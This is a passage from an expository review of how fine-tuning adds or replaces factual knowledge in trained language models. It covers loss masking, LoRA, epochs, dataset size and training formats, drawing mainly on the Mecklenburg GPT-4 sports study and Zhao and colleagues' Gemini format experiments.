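# Adding and replacing knowledge in older language models by fine-tuning: the effect of data format, epochs and dataset size

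## What it means to add knowledge to a finished language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it can state about the world depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of text. The weights stop changing when training ends, so they contain no information about later events. Knowledge injection means changing a trained model's weights so that it can state and use facts it did not have. Researchers have tried this with news stories, medical guidelines and invented facts, with results ranging from near-perfect recall to very little. Much of this variation comes from how they wrote the training data, how often they repeated it, and what they accepted as proof that a model had learned a fact.

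### The knowledge cutoff

Developers collect training text before training starts, largely from web crawls and saved copies of sites such as Wikipedia. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which little or none of that text was written.

A model's knowledge cutoff is less precise than a single date suggests. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested which monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from 2016 to 2023, each model predicted best. Models trained on the Pile, an open text collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, predicted the March 2020 versions best. The RedPajama models predicted versions from 2019 best, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced such mismatches to old pages that persist in new web crawls and to near-duplicates that survive the developers' filters.

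A stated cutoff date does not reliably show where a model's knowledge ends. For Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a cutoff of January 2025 according to Anthropic and April 2024 according to the model itself, but measured two breaks in the model's knowledge, in February 2023 and December 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats the release date as the only strict upper bound on a model's knowledge. Careful experimenters therefore test what a model knows before they train it. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), which tests the fine-tuning services sold by OpenAI and Google, drew questions from Associated Press stories of September 2024 and dropped every question that GPT-4o could already answer.

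### Why train the old model at all

Training a new model on more recent text would give it more recent knowledge, but Cheng and colleagues call retraining prohibitively expensive for keeping up with sources that change daily. Retraining also doesn't add facts that never reach the public web, such as a company's internal records.

The usual alternative to fine-tuning is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A program splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. For each question, it searches the index for the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) compared the two methods, and retrieval did significantly better, according to Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) in *From Style to Facts*. But the search can miss the right passage, and Wu and colleagues point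 out that models do not reliably follow the supplied text, especially when it contradicts what they learned in training. Zhao and colleagues add that fine-tuning is the only practical option for some users.

Retrieval remains the standard to beat. Many experiments simulate a perfect search by giving the original model the fact along with the question. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, wrote invented facts into Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Under lenient grading, the original model answered 4% of their questions correctly without the fact in the prompt and 91% with it, which leaves a method that changes the weights room to improve between those two scores.

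### The loss and the mask

During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program checks how much of it went to the token that actually follows. The loss adds up the shortfall:

`L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_<t)`

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given all the tokens before it. The mask, m_t, is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The training program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L.

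A fact invented by O'Neill and colleagues illustrates the mask's effect: "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." A developer can write this fact as a document or as a question with an answer.

| Format | Tokens with m = 0 | Tokens with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | none | Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. |
| Question-answer pair | What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C? | It melts. |

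Every token in the document counts toward the loss, so training raises the probability of "metal" after "Zorvathine is a" and of "−10" after "cooled below". This is continued pretraining, the original training procedure applied to new documents. In the question-answer pair, only the answer, "It melts", counts toward the loss, which is the common form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The question still affects the prediction because the model processes it before the answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) writes the log-probability of the whole pair as two terms, one for the question and one for the answer given the question, and sets the question term to zero. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) expresses the same rule as a factor of 1 for answer tokens and 0 for all others.

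In the pair above, the temperature appears only on the masked side. That pair alone never trains the model to produce "−10 °C", so it does little to prepare the model to answer a question about the temperature at which Zorvathine melts. A developer who wants the model to answer that too should add a second question whose answer is the temperature.

The mask is a convention, and practice varies. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that Hugging Face's Transformers, the most common training library, allows only prompt weights of 0 or 1, whereas OpenAI's service accepted fractional ones until January 2024. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also counts the question's tokens toward the loss and leaves out only the fixed markers that separate the speakers. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), some training rows combine the two formats, with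 a masked block that states the fact followed by a document that assumes it and counts in full toward the loss. Wu and colleagues used a chat service that takes only prompts and responses. They tried a prompt that told the model to learn a piece of information, with the bare statement as the response.

So format and mask are separate choices, but a comparison of articles with question-answer pairs can change both at once. Zhao and colleagues found the pairs much more effective in such a comparison.

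### Which weights change: LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer computing resources and which most of the smaller experiments now use. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA freezes W and computes with W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

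A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 each, for a total of 131,072, or 1/128 as many as W. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two kinds of matrix, which cut the file they had to save from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, a developer can add BA to W, and the model then runs as fast as before.

Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task needs only a low-rank change. They tested this on language-understanding benchmarks, database queries and summaries, but not on storing thousands of unrelated facts, which is a different kind of task. They also adapted only the attention matrices, the part of the network that moves information between positions in a text. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites evidence that factual associations sit in the other main part, the MLP layers, and O'Neill and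 colleagues applied their rank-16 additions to both. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA limits catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skills through new training, better than full fine-tuning does, but is more sensitive to the learning rate, the size of each training step. Commercial services may not disclose which method they use. OpenAI, for example, did not tell Wu and colleagues whether its service used low-rank training.

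### Epochs, dataset size and variations

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 news questions for up to 30 epochs, with one question per update. Over 30 epochs, that makes 1,500 updates, and each fact appears 30 times in the same words. By contrast, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* includes comparison models that each trained for one epoch on 10,000 documents about a single fact, with no document repeated.

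"Dataset size" can mean the number of facts or the amount of text about them. Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024) scaled their data both ways in *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, because a dataset that grows only in tokens can cover some facts heavily and others hardly at all.

A variation is a differently worded text or question that carries the same fact. Variations and epochs both raise the number of exposures, so a study that changes one without controlling the other cannot separate their effects. O'Neill and colleagues held the number of updates at 24 and compared one sentence, repeated in two fixed formats, with 24 different examples that restated the fact, asked about it or drew a consequence from it. However, they found that the repeated sentence changed the weights more than the varied examples did, so the two conditions differ in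 the size of the change as well as in the wording.

### Adding a fact and overwriting one

Fine-tuning can add a fact that a model lacks or overwrite one that is out of date. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o could not correctly answer a question about a baseball player's debut in September 2024, so teaching it the answer adds knowledge. A model with older data would give 18 as the minimum age for pitolisant, a narcolepsy drug. American regulators have since approved the drug from the age of 6, so teaching the model the new minimum means overwriting the old one.

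The loss has the same form whether fine-tuning adds a fact or replaces one, but the model's starting probabilities differ. If the model has not learned an answer, it spreads probability over many possible next tokens. If it has learned an old answer, such as a minimum age of "18" for a drug, much of the probability is already on that answer. Because the probabilities sum to one, training has to move probability from the old answer to the new one. A successful update also has to change related answers, such as the response to a doctor who asks whether a seven-year-old can have the drug. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) reports that training on facts that contradict what a model has learned damages its existing knowledge far more than adding new facts does.

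Researchers must again test the model first to find out whether training will add a fact or replace one. Wu and colleagues invented new names for functions in scikit-learn, a Python library, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under the old name, so each new name replaced one the model could already give. For medical guidelines, they kept questions on which the model did not already give the new answer. That filter is looser because it also keeps questions on which the model could give neither the old answer nor the new one. Zorvathine is a mixed case because the name is new but the claim contradicts what any model has learned about metals and cold.

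### Levels of test

Suppose a developer has trained a model on the question-answer pair about Zorvathine. The test questions can stand at very different distances from it.

| Level | Example question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C? | It melts. |
| Paraphrase | If Zorvathine gets colder than −10 °C, what does it do? | It turns liquid. |
| Application | A workshop has a solid bar of Zorvathine and needs it liquid. What should it do? | Chill the bar below −10 °C. |
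| Multi-step inference | Could a Zorvathine flask hold liquid nitrogen? | No. Liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C, so the flask would melt. |
| Unrelated knowledge | At what temperature does iron melt? | About 1,538 °C, as before training. |

Transfer is success on questions that need the fact but differ from the training examples in form or reasoning. The last row checks for damage. Some of these checks test knowledge close to the new fact and others test more distant abilities, so a model could pass one kind and fail the other. *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (2025) tests other facts about the same person and calls this "locality". O'Neill and colleagues used 100 questions from general tests of arithmetic, academic knowledge and format-following.

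Correct answers to questions in the trained wording are weak evidence that a model will pass the other tests, because training lowers L on particular strings, and linking one exact question to one exact answer is enough to lower it. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu and colleagues found that the OpenAI models reproduced the trained answers almost perfectly after 30 epochs. On modified questions, the average over all five models was 37%, lowered by the two Gemini models, which barely memorized even the training set. Wu and colleagues also taught the models the weight, height and other details of 25 invented people, then asked yes-or-no questions such as whether a given person weighed more than 150 pounds. GPT-4o mini improved the most, from 38% to 45%, which is still no better than guessing. No model improved on questions that compared two of the people.

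In a more revealing check, they took news questions the models had been trained on and changed the year to a future one, so that the only right response was to decline to answer. All the models did badly, which suggests that training had tied the answers to the general look of the questions.

A program that scores such answers by comparing strings would mark "It turns liquid" wrong if the reference answer were "It melts". Researchers therefore ask a second language model whether the response matches the reference answer. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o and found that it rejected far fewer correct answers than exact matching did. Zhao and colleagues had a Gemini model score each answer 0 or 1 and reported the average.

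O'Neill and colleagues graded every answer twice. Strict grading requires the conclusion the question asked for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that contains the relevant fact without resolving the question. An answer to the flask question that states only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes the lenient standard but fails the strict one. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model recites a fact without using it. This difference was 26 to 28 percentage points after training on one repeated sentence, and 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples.

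Percentages from different papers are thus hard to compare without knowing which level each one comes from and how strict the grader was. It also helps to know when in training the researchers tested the model. Wu and colleagues report the best score among all the epoch counts they tried, which somewhat overstates the method's performance, because a developer has to choose the number of epochs without seeing the test results.

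## Teaching GPT-4 about later sporting events: more questions or more epochs

A developer can make a fact appear more often in training by writing new questions about it or by running the same questions for more epochs. Mecklenburg and colleagues at Microsoft compared the two methods in March 2024, in an early attempt to teach a large commercial model about events after its cutoff.

They used GPT-4 (version 0613), which has a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. They took the text of five Wikipedia articles about 2023 sporting events: the Cricket World Cup, the Super Bowl, the Women's World Cup in football, the American college basketball championship (NCAA) and the Masters golf tournament (labelled PGA in the paper). A sixth article, about the 2018 men's football World Cup, served as a control because GPT-4's training data already covered that tournament.

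Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 answered 71.2% of the questions about the 2018 World Cup correctly. Its scores on the new events ranged from 6.1% for the Super Bowl to 24.2% for the basketball championship, so most of the training added facts rather than overwriting existing ones. The scores were above zero partly because organisers settle some details years ahead. For example, the host cities of the 2023 Women's World Cup became public in March 2021.

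In all the main experiments, Mecklenburg and colleagues trained LoRA additions of rank 16 for 3 epochs and counted only the answers toward the loss. With a batch size of 1, the weights changed after every question. They trained a separate LoRA addition on each question set, so no model had to learn more than one event. GPT-4 also graded the answers as right or wrong.

### Counting tokens and counting facts

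Mecklenburg and colleagues built their training questions in two ways. For the token-based sets, they gave GPT-4 one section of an article at a time and had it write question-answer pairs, ten per request, until the pairs contained ten times as many tokens as the section. These pairs formed the 10x set, and the 1x and 5x sets were subsets of it. This method controls the amount of training text per section but not which facts the questions cover.

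For the fact-based sets, GPT-4 broke each article into atomic facts, statements too simple to divide further, such as "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters." It then wrote ten question-answer pairs for each fact, starting with direct questions and paraphrasing them to reach ten. The 1x, 5x and 10x sets have one, five and ten questions per fact.

GPT-4 could skip a fact that had too little to do with the event, and the team checked the skipped facts by hand. They agreed to drop a remark about Russia's losses in the fight against Nazism, from a quotation in the 2018 article. They kept a fact about religious leaders who had petitioned the head of the NFL, because the petition concerned the location of the Super Bowl. A few useless facts remained, including that Westwood One is a company.

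The test questions came from the same procedures at 1x scale. The team removed any that exactly matched a training question, but close paraphrases could remain. A correct answer therefore shows success at the paraphrase level described above, at most.

### Gains that shrink as the set grows

Training on the 1x token-based sets more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy on each of the five new events. Mecklenburg and colleagues describe most of their results as relative gains like this one, but the final accuracy also depends on the starting score. Doubling would give about 12% for the Super Bowl, which started at 6.1%, and about 48% for the basketball championship, which started at 24.2%.

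The 5x sets brought further large gains on all five events. The biggest was for golf, where accuracy rose by 78.6% relative to the 1x model, enough to lift a score of 40% to 71%, for example. From 5x to 10x, the basketball score rose by only 1%, though the cricket score still rose by 26.8%.

On the 2018 World Cup, accuracy rose by 17.4% from 1x to 5x and then fell noticeably at 10x. Mecklenburg and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's original training data had described this event in many styles, and that heavy training on one style of question made its knowledge less flexible. Their fact-based results count against a simple version of this explanation, because the 10x fact-based set for the same event contained about twice as many tokens, also written by GPT-4 as questions and answers, and caused no drop. The decline may have had more to do with which facts the token-based questions repeated,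 or with chance in a single training run.

No fine-tuned model matched retrieval, in which the original GPT-4 answered using a search of the same articles. Mecklenburg and colleagues report a remaining gap of 16% or less on the token-based tests.

Scores on the fact-based tests rose more steadily from 1x to 5x to 10x, but they too stayed below retrieval. With ten questions per fact (10x), the fine-tuned model trailed retrieval on the new events by about as much as GPT-4 without fine-tuning did on the control, the 2018 World Cup, which it had learned about in its original training.

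### The facts that no question covered

To see why the token-based gains shrank, Mecklenburg and colleagues checked which atomic facts the token-based questions covered. They used an OpenAI model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They counted a question as covering a fact if the similarity between their lists was at least 0.945, where 1 is the maximum.

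By this measure, about 20% of the facts had no question even in the 10x sets, while one fact in the overview of the Women's World Cup article had more than 25. A stricter threshold would leave more facts uncovered. Going from 1x to 5x added many more new facts than going from 5x to 10x, so much of the extra text at 10x repeated what the 5x set already contained.

A test set from the same generator hides this problem. If GPT-4 tends to leave out a fact when it writes training questions, it will tend to leave it out of the test questions too, so the omission doesn't lower the score. Mecklenburg and colleagues therefore used the fact-based test, which has a question for every fact, for the models trained on token-based sets.

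| Event | Change in score on the fact-based test, 1x models |
|---|---|
| Golf and cricket | down 18–19% |
| Women's World Cup | down 5.5% |
| Basketball | up about 2% |
| Super Bowl | up about 3% |

They attributed the two small increases to chance. At 5x, the scores fell for every new event, by between 12.8% (Women's World Cup) and 37.3% (golf), and the losses at 10x followed the same pattern. The 2018 World Cup score fell by at most 10%, because GPT-4 already knew many of the facts that the questions had missed. On the new events, the token-based test substantially overstated how much of each article the model had learned.

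The advantage of the fact-based sets is harder to measure because they were also larger. With one question per fact, they had 1.9 to 2.7 times as many tokens as the article, and with ten questions per fact, 20 to 29 times as many. The corresponding token-based sets had 1 and 10 times as many, so each fact-based set had roughly two to three times as much text as the token-based set with the same label. It would be fairer to compare the 5x fact-based sets, which were 10 to 15 times the article's length, with the 10x token-based sets. Mecklenburg and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and recommend that future work hold either the number of tokens or the number of facts constant. Their main argument for fact-based sets is that every listed fact is guaranteed to get a question.

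### Thirty exposures, arranged in two ways

A larger question set also means longer training. To separate the two effects, Mecklenburg and colleagues repeated the training on the fact-based sets for 6 epochs instead of 3.

| Questions per fact | Epochs | Exposures per question | Exposures per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
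| 10 | 6 | 6 | 60 |

Doubling the epochs from 3 to 6 helped considerably in some cases. The basketball score rose by 15 percentage points with one question per fact, and the golf score rose by 10 points with ten questions per fact. The golf result shows that 3 epochs were too few even for the largest sets.

Comparing the two rows with 30 exposures per fact shows the effect of using more questions, because the training budget is about the same. For an article with 200 facts, five questions per fact for 6 epochs make 200 × 5 × 6 = 6,000 updates, and ten questions per fact for 3 epochs also make 200 × 10 × 3 = 6,000. Ten questions for 3 epochs scored higher on all six events, though on some by only 3–5%.

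Six wins out of six overstates the strength of this result. On cricket, the larger set beat a failed run. In that run, with five questions and 6 epochs, the training loss fell extremely low and the model overfitted, matching the training answers so closely that it did worse on new questions. Mecklenburg and colleagues blame an untuned learning rate and their practice of always keeping the final version of the model. The narrowest margins are also not much bigger than the 2–3% differences the team attributed to chance elsewhere.

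The test also favours variety because the same model wrote the training and test questions. A set with ten wordings of a fact is more likely than a set with five to include one that closely resembles the test question. Part of the advantage could come from that resemblance and would shrink with questions from real users, who phrase things differently. New questions still did better than extra epochs, but by a modest amount and on one kind of test.

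Mecklenburg and colleagues did not search for the best settings and saw signs that 3 epochs left the models undertrained, so fine-tuning may be able to reach higher accuracy, and come closer to retrieval, than their results show. They also tested only sports articles and did not measure how the training affected GPT-4's knowledge of other subjects.

### Later evidence on repetition

More recent experiments also support using new wordings, with conditions. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued the pretraining of OLMo-2, a family of open models, on research papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were not in its training data. Every update included the new documents, and general text filled the rest of the batch. In a smaller experiment with six documents and a batch size of 64, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on questions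 requiring inference improved for about 20 exposures to the original text, then fell sharply. When training rotated through the original and nine paraphrases, the score improved until about 40 exposures.

The benefit of paraphrases depended on the batch size. With larger batches, more general text accompanied each exposure, which also limited overfitting. At a batch size of 256, plain repetition nearly matched paraphrases on inference questions, and it did better on factual recall in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) did slightly worse with paraphrases. Lee and colleagues use the batch size to explain why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrasing. Mecklenburg and colleagues trained on one question at a time and mixed in no general text, conditions that make repetition especially likely to cause overfitting.

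The best number of epochs also differs between studies. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) got its best results with two epochs on rewritten news documents. Even within one experiment, the best number can depend on the measure. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs on ordinary task data. Validation loss, measured on examples held out of training, was best at around 2 epochs, but a judge model rated the answers after 8 epochs as at least as good. A developer who stops when the validation loss starts to rise may therefore stop too early. Keeping the final model without testing earlier versions is also risky, as the overfitted cricket run shows.

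For some kinds of fine-tuning, repeating a small dataset is clearly better than training once on a larger one. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this with long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other areas. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on hard mathematics and science tests after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one epoch on 51,200 examples, with 51,200 updates in each case.

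This is consistent with the GPT-4 result because the two kinds of training teach different things. The model learned a way of working through problems from the solutions, and solutions with wrong final answers taught this about as well as correct ones. With repetition, it also learned to finish its responses, completing 89% of them after 32 epochs compared with 24% after one. A model can learn habits like these from a small sample, but it can't learn who won a tournament from examples about other tournaments. A smaller dataset is therefore safe for knowledge injection only if it still contains every fact, as both of Mecklenburg and colleagues' 30-exposure sets did.

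### How large a question set needs to be

The need for full coverage also explains why some methods require far more questions than others. *DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods from IBM researchers as the number of synthetic questions grew. The first, PA-RAG, was introduced in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025). It trains only on question-answer pairs and gives each question several differently worded answers, so that the model does not tie a fact to one phrasing. The second, DKL (Decoupled Knowledge Learning), trains on the documents themselves and adds a small number of questions.

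DKL separates the learning of facts from the ability to follow instructions. Developers usually produce a base model by pretraining on text and then train it further into an "instruct" model that answers requests. Continued pretraining on documents can damage the skills gained in that later stage. DKL therefore trains a LoRA addition on the base model, with every token of the documents and questions counting toward the loss, and then transfers the resulting change in the weights to the instruct model:

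`W_final = W_instruct + α ΔW`

Here ΔW is the change learned on the base model, and α, a number from 0.25 to 1, sets how much of that change to apply. The researchers choose the α that gives the best results on validation questions.

They tested both methods on a technical manual of 15,225 words, using Mistral-7B and 313 test questions. They measured the size of a question set as the ratio of its word count to the manual's. With five retrieved passages in the prompt, DKL's accuracy differed by 2.24% between ratios of 0.5 and 4. That is seven questions, about the standard error the paper reports for DKL in this setting, so the eightfold increase in questions made no clear difference. PA-RAG improved by more than 10% over the same range. PA-RAG's question sets were actually about five times larger than their stated ratios, because the word count left out the additional answers to each question.

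The methods respond differently to more questions because they use the questions for different purposes. In PA-RAG, only the answers train the model, so a fact that appears in no answer adds nothing to the loss. More questions bring in facts that the smaller set missed, but gaps can remain. In PA-RAG's original experiments, where Mixtral rather than GPT-4 wrote the questions, thousands of questions still left about 16% of the tokens in one manual uncovered. Using several answers per question reduced that to about 6%. In DKL, every sentence of the manual counts toward the loss, even if no question covers it. The questions mainly help the model retrieve what it has learned from the text, and a modest number seems to be enough for that.

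A second experiment tested this with questions about only the first three of the manual's five chapters. Without retrieved passages, the questions raised accuracy on those chapters by 26.4 percentage points compared with training on the documents alone. Accuracy on the other two chapters rose by 2.66 points. Bhushan and colleagues present this as evidence that partial coverage helps with the rest of the text, but the improvement there is slight and far smaller than on the chapters the questions covered.

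Uneven coverage can also cause wrong answers. In a collection of long articles, the researchers found that the question writer had asked repeatedly about the short-term AI risks in one passage but only once about the long-term risks. When asked about long-term risks, models trained mainly on the short-term questions often answered with short-term risks, even when the right passage was in the prompt. Without retrieval, PA-RAG's accuracy on these articles was 10.8%, below the untrained model's 17.6%, while DKL reached 25.8%.

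The comparison is not entirely fair. The DKL models trained until the training loss settled, while training of the PA-RAG models stopped based on validation loss, possibly too early. The model could also answer 53.7% of the manual's questions without help before fine-tuning, so the manual is a less clean test of new knowledge than the 2023 sporting events. But PA-RAG's need for a large set fits the coverage problem that Mecklenburg and colleagues found two years earlier.

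Much larger training sets can close most of the gap between fine-tuning and retrieval on some tests. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 200 Wikipedia passages and generated up to 4,000 times as much text from them. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 31.3% of questions about the passages before training and 89.6% after training on plain question-answer pairs at that scale. The original model scored 91.4% when it had the correct passage in its prompt. The largest sets in the GPT-4 experiment were less than 30 times the length of their articles.

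Adding data helped much less on harder material. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on question-answer pairs and tested it on multiple-choice questions about long documents. Increasing the training data about 17-fold, from 27 million to 455 million tokens, raised accuracy from 47.5% to 52.3%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found a log-linear pattern on the same benchmark with another kind of synthetic text, which described how the people and things in the documents relate to one another. This means that each doubling of the data adds roughly the same number of points, so each further point takes more text than the last.

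The text also has to stay varied. Tang and colleagues tested SEAL, which trains its text generator to produce data that raises the target model's score. SEAL did well with small sets but levelled off at 74.2% on the Wikipedia questions, and they found that its outputs had become very similar.

These studies mostly increase the amount of text about a fixed set of facts. Adding more facts is different because the LoRA additions need room to store them. Figuerola Hurtado (2026), in *Data Quality over Capacity*, trained a small Gemma model on eight paraphrased questions for every claim in a collection of documents. At rank 64, the share of known-answer questions it got right fell from 71% with 25 documents to 50% with 50 documents. Doubling the rank to 128 raised it to 64%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop suggests that the rank of 16 that was enough for one sporting event per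 model might be too low for hundreds of events in the same model.

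## The same facts as articles, question-answer pairs and other formats

Every training set in the GPT-4 experiment consisted of questions and answers. Developers usually get new information as articles, reports or manuals. Training on those texts directly would save the work of rewriting them, and would also resemble the training that gave the model most of its knowledge. To test this approach, Zhao and colleagues at Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in March 2025 trained Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts in five formats, then gave every trained model six kinds of test.

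### Recent events and tones of voice

They started with two uses of fine-tuning, one with a reputation for failing and one that usually works. For the first, they used LoRA to train Gemini 1.5 Pro for 40 epochs on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the models' cutoff of November 2023. A language model picked three to five facts from each article that nobody could have known before 2024 and wrote a question about each. One question asked for the heat index in Iba, in the Philippines, on April 28, 2024. The answer, 53 °C, came from an article of about 30,000 characters. The trained models answered 11% of the questions correctly.

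For the second, a language model rewrote 1,500 short chatbot exchanges in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic and sycophantic. Zhao and colleagues trained separate models on 500 to 700 exchanges in each tone, again for 40 epochs. An evaluator model then received responses from all ten kinds of model and matched 96.3% of them to the correct tone, compared with an average of 10% for random matching.

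Zhao and colleagues argue that the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that fine-tuning can teach a style but not facts, as developers often conclude from results like these. A tone is one small piece of information, while the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone models were trained and tested on chat exchanges, but the article models were trained on long documents and tested with questions. The two percentages also measure different things, since it is much easier to tell ten known tones apart than to produce a temperature from memory.

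### Separating the possible causes

To find out which differences mattered, Zhao and colleagues varied them separately.

| What varied | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or 4,000 |
| Kind of information | Numerical, categorical or emotional |
| Subject | A real entity, an invented entity, or a persona for the model to adopt |
| Training format | Question-answer pairs, longer conversations that include such a pair, role-play questions, Wikipedia-style articles, or reasoning problems |
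| Test | Direct question, conversational question, role-play question, blank in an article, unfinished sentence in an article, or reasoning problem |

The real entities came from very short Wikipedia articles about people, places, companies, foods, plants and animals. Each had an invented counterpart, such as Gotthard Dietrich for the Swiss football referee Gottfried Dienst. Zhao and colleagues made up the facts, even for the real entities, so that the language model could not already know them. They wrote the facts in pairs that could not both be true, such as Dietrich giving 317 or 305 yellow cards in his career, and randomly chose which one to teach.

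In a question-answer pair, the user asks for the fact and the response states it. The reasoning problems use a fact as a step towards answering a different question. One asks how many members of parliament a diplomat in Australia might aim to meet. The response works out the size of the parliament, mentions that an invented High Commissioner, Brenton Browder, met 107 members, and suggests a target of 100 to 110. Each article-style example gives many facts about one entity in a few paragraphs of description.

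Each fact received about 10,000 characters of training text in every format. For one entity with 20 facts, that came to 200,000 characters, enough for about 777 question-answer pairs, 677 role-play pairs, 430 longer conversations, 340 reasoning problems or 100 articles. The question-answer pairs averaged about 39 per fact, so over 100 epochs each fact appeared nearly 3,900 times, compared with at most 60 in the GPT-4 experiment.

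This heavy repetition may explain why Zhao and colleagues had far more success with Gemini than Wu and colleagues did. After 30 epochs on Google's commercial service, the best Gemini model in *FineTuneBench* could answer only 5% of the news questions it had trained on. Wu and colleagues suspected that the service's fine-tuning method was too weak to overcome the models' earlier training to decline such questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned facts well under other conditions, so the model was probably not the obstacle. The two studies differ in both the number of exposures and the training set-up, so it is unclear which made the difference.

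Zhao and colleagues describe their work as more than 4,000 fine-tuning experiments, counting each test of a model as an experiment. They trained nearly 700 models on 350 datasets and gave each model six tests, for about 4,200 results. The results for each combination with 20 facts are averages over ten datasets about different entities. The sets of 200 and 4,000 facts had only one run each because of the cost.

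They also checked that the test questions were answerable by keeping only those that a model got right with the relevant information in its prompt, which was about 99% of them. A wrong answer from a fine-tuned model therefore usually means that it failed to store or recall the fact. The check is less reliable for reasoning problems, because including a fact in the prompt also hints that it is relevant, and a fine-tuned model doesn't get that hint.

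### Articles did worse even on tests made of articles

With 20 facts, models generally scored best when the test resembled their training data. Models trained on question-answer pairs and tested in the same format scored highest, and they still did well when the wording was more conversational or addressed the model as if it were the person being asked about.

Models trained on articles scored relatively low on every test, especially on direct questions. They did worse than models trained on question-answer pairs even at filling a blank in an article and at finishing an interrupted sentence in one. The same pattern appeared in Gemini Pro and Flash.

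Some of the advantage on direct questions may come from training questions that resemble the test questions, as in the GPT-4 experiment. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, but it can't explain the results of the article tests, where the training format that more closely resembled the test did worse.

The question-answer sets are also unlikely to have mentioned the facts more often than the articles did. One published example of an article, about the shrub *Ephedra khinganica*, contains more than a dozen numbers, including the length of the shrub's stems and the number of valleys where it grows (142). If the other articles were as detailed, 100 of them would mention each fact more often than 39 question-answer pairs do.

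The mask may even have favoured the articles. In the published example, the article is a chatbot's long response to a short request. If the loss was computed only on responses, it covered almost all of the article but only the brief answer in each question-answer pair. The model would then have trained on many more tokens from articles than from question-answer pairs with the same total number of characters.

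Those extra tokens could also be part of the problem. The number is a large part of what the model has to learn from an answer such as "Nadeem Faraz has cited 10 different authors as influences", but in an article it is one token among hundreds, and most of the loss comes from descriptive wording that isn't tested. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They suspect a limit on "random access", meaning that a model can continue a long text it has learned but can't retrieve a fact from the middle when asked for it directly.

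Wu and colleagues found some independent support for question-answer training. On their news questions, training on bare statements or on statements with masked words did no better than training on direct question-answer pairs.

Question-answer pairs, usually the strongest format, did poorly on reasoning tests, where training on other reasoning problems worked best. Models trained on reasoning problems were worse at direct questions. Scores on reasoning tests were fairly low whatever the format. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is related to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer a question that starts from B.

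Zhao and colleagues targeted datasets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and expected different trends in much larger training runs. Their rankings therefore don't show how synthetic chats compare with thousands of synthetic documents about a single claim.

### The same events through four tasks

A match between training and test formats probably helped the tone models, and it can explain why reasoning problems were the best preparation for reasoning tests, but not why question-answer pairs beat articles on article tests. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (Jan, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared formats that help to separate the effect of this match from the effect of requiring the model to recall the fact during training.

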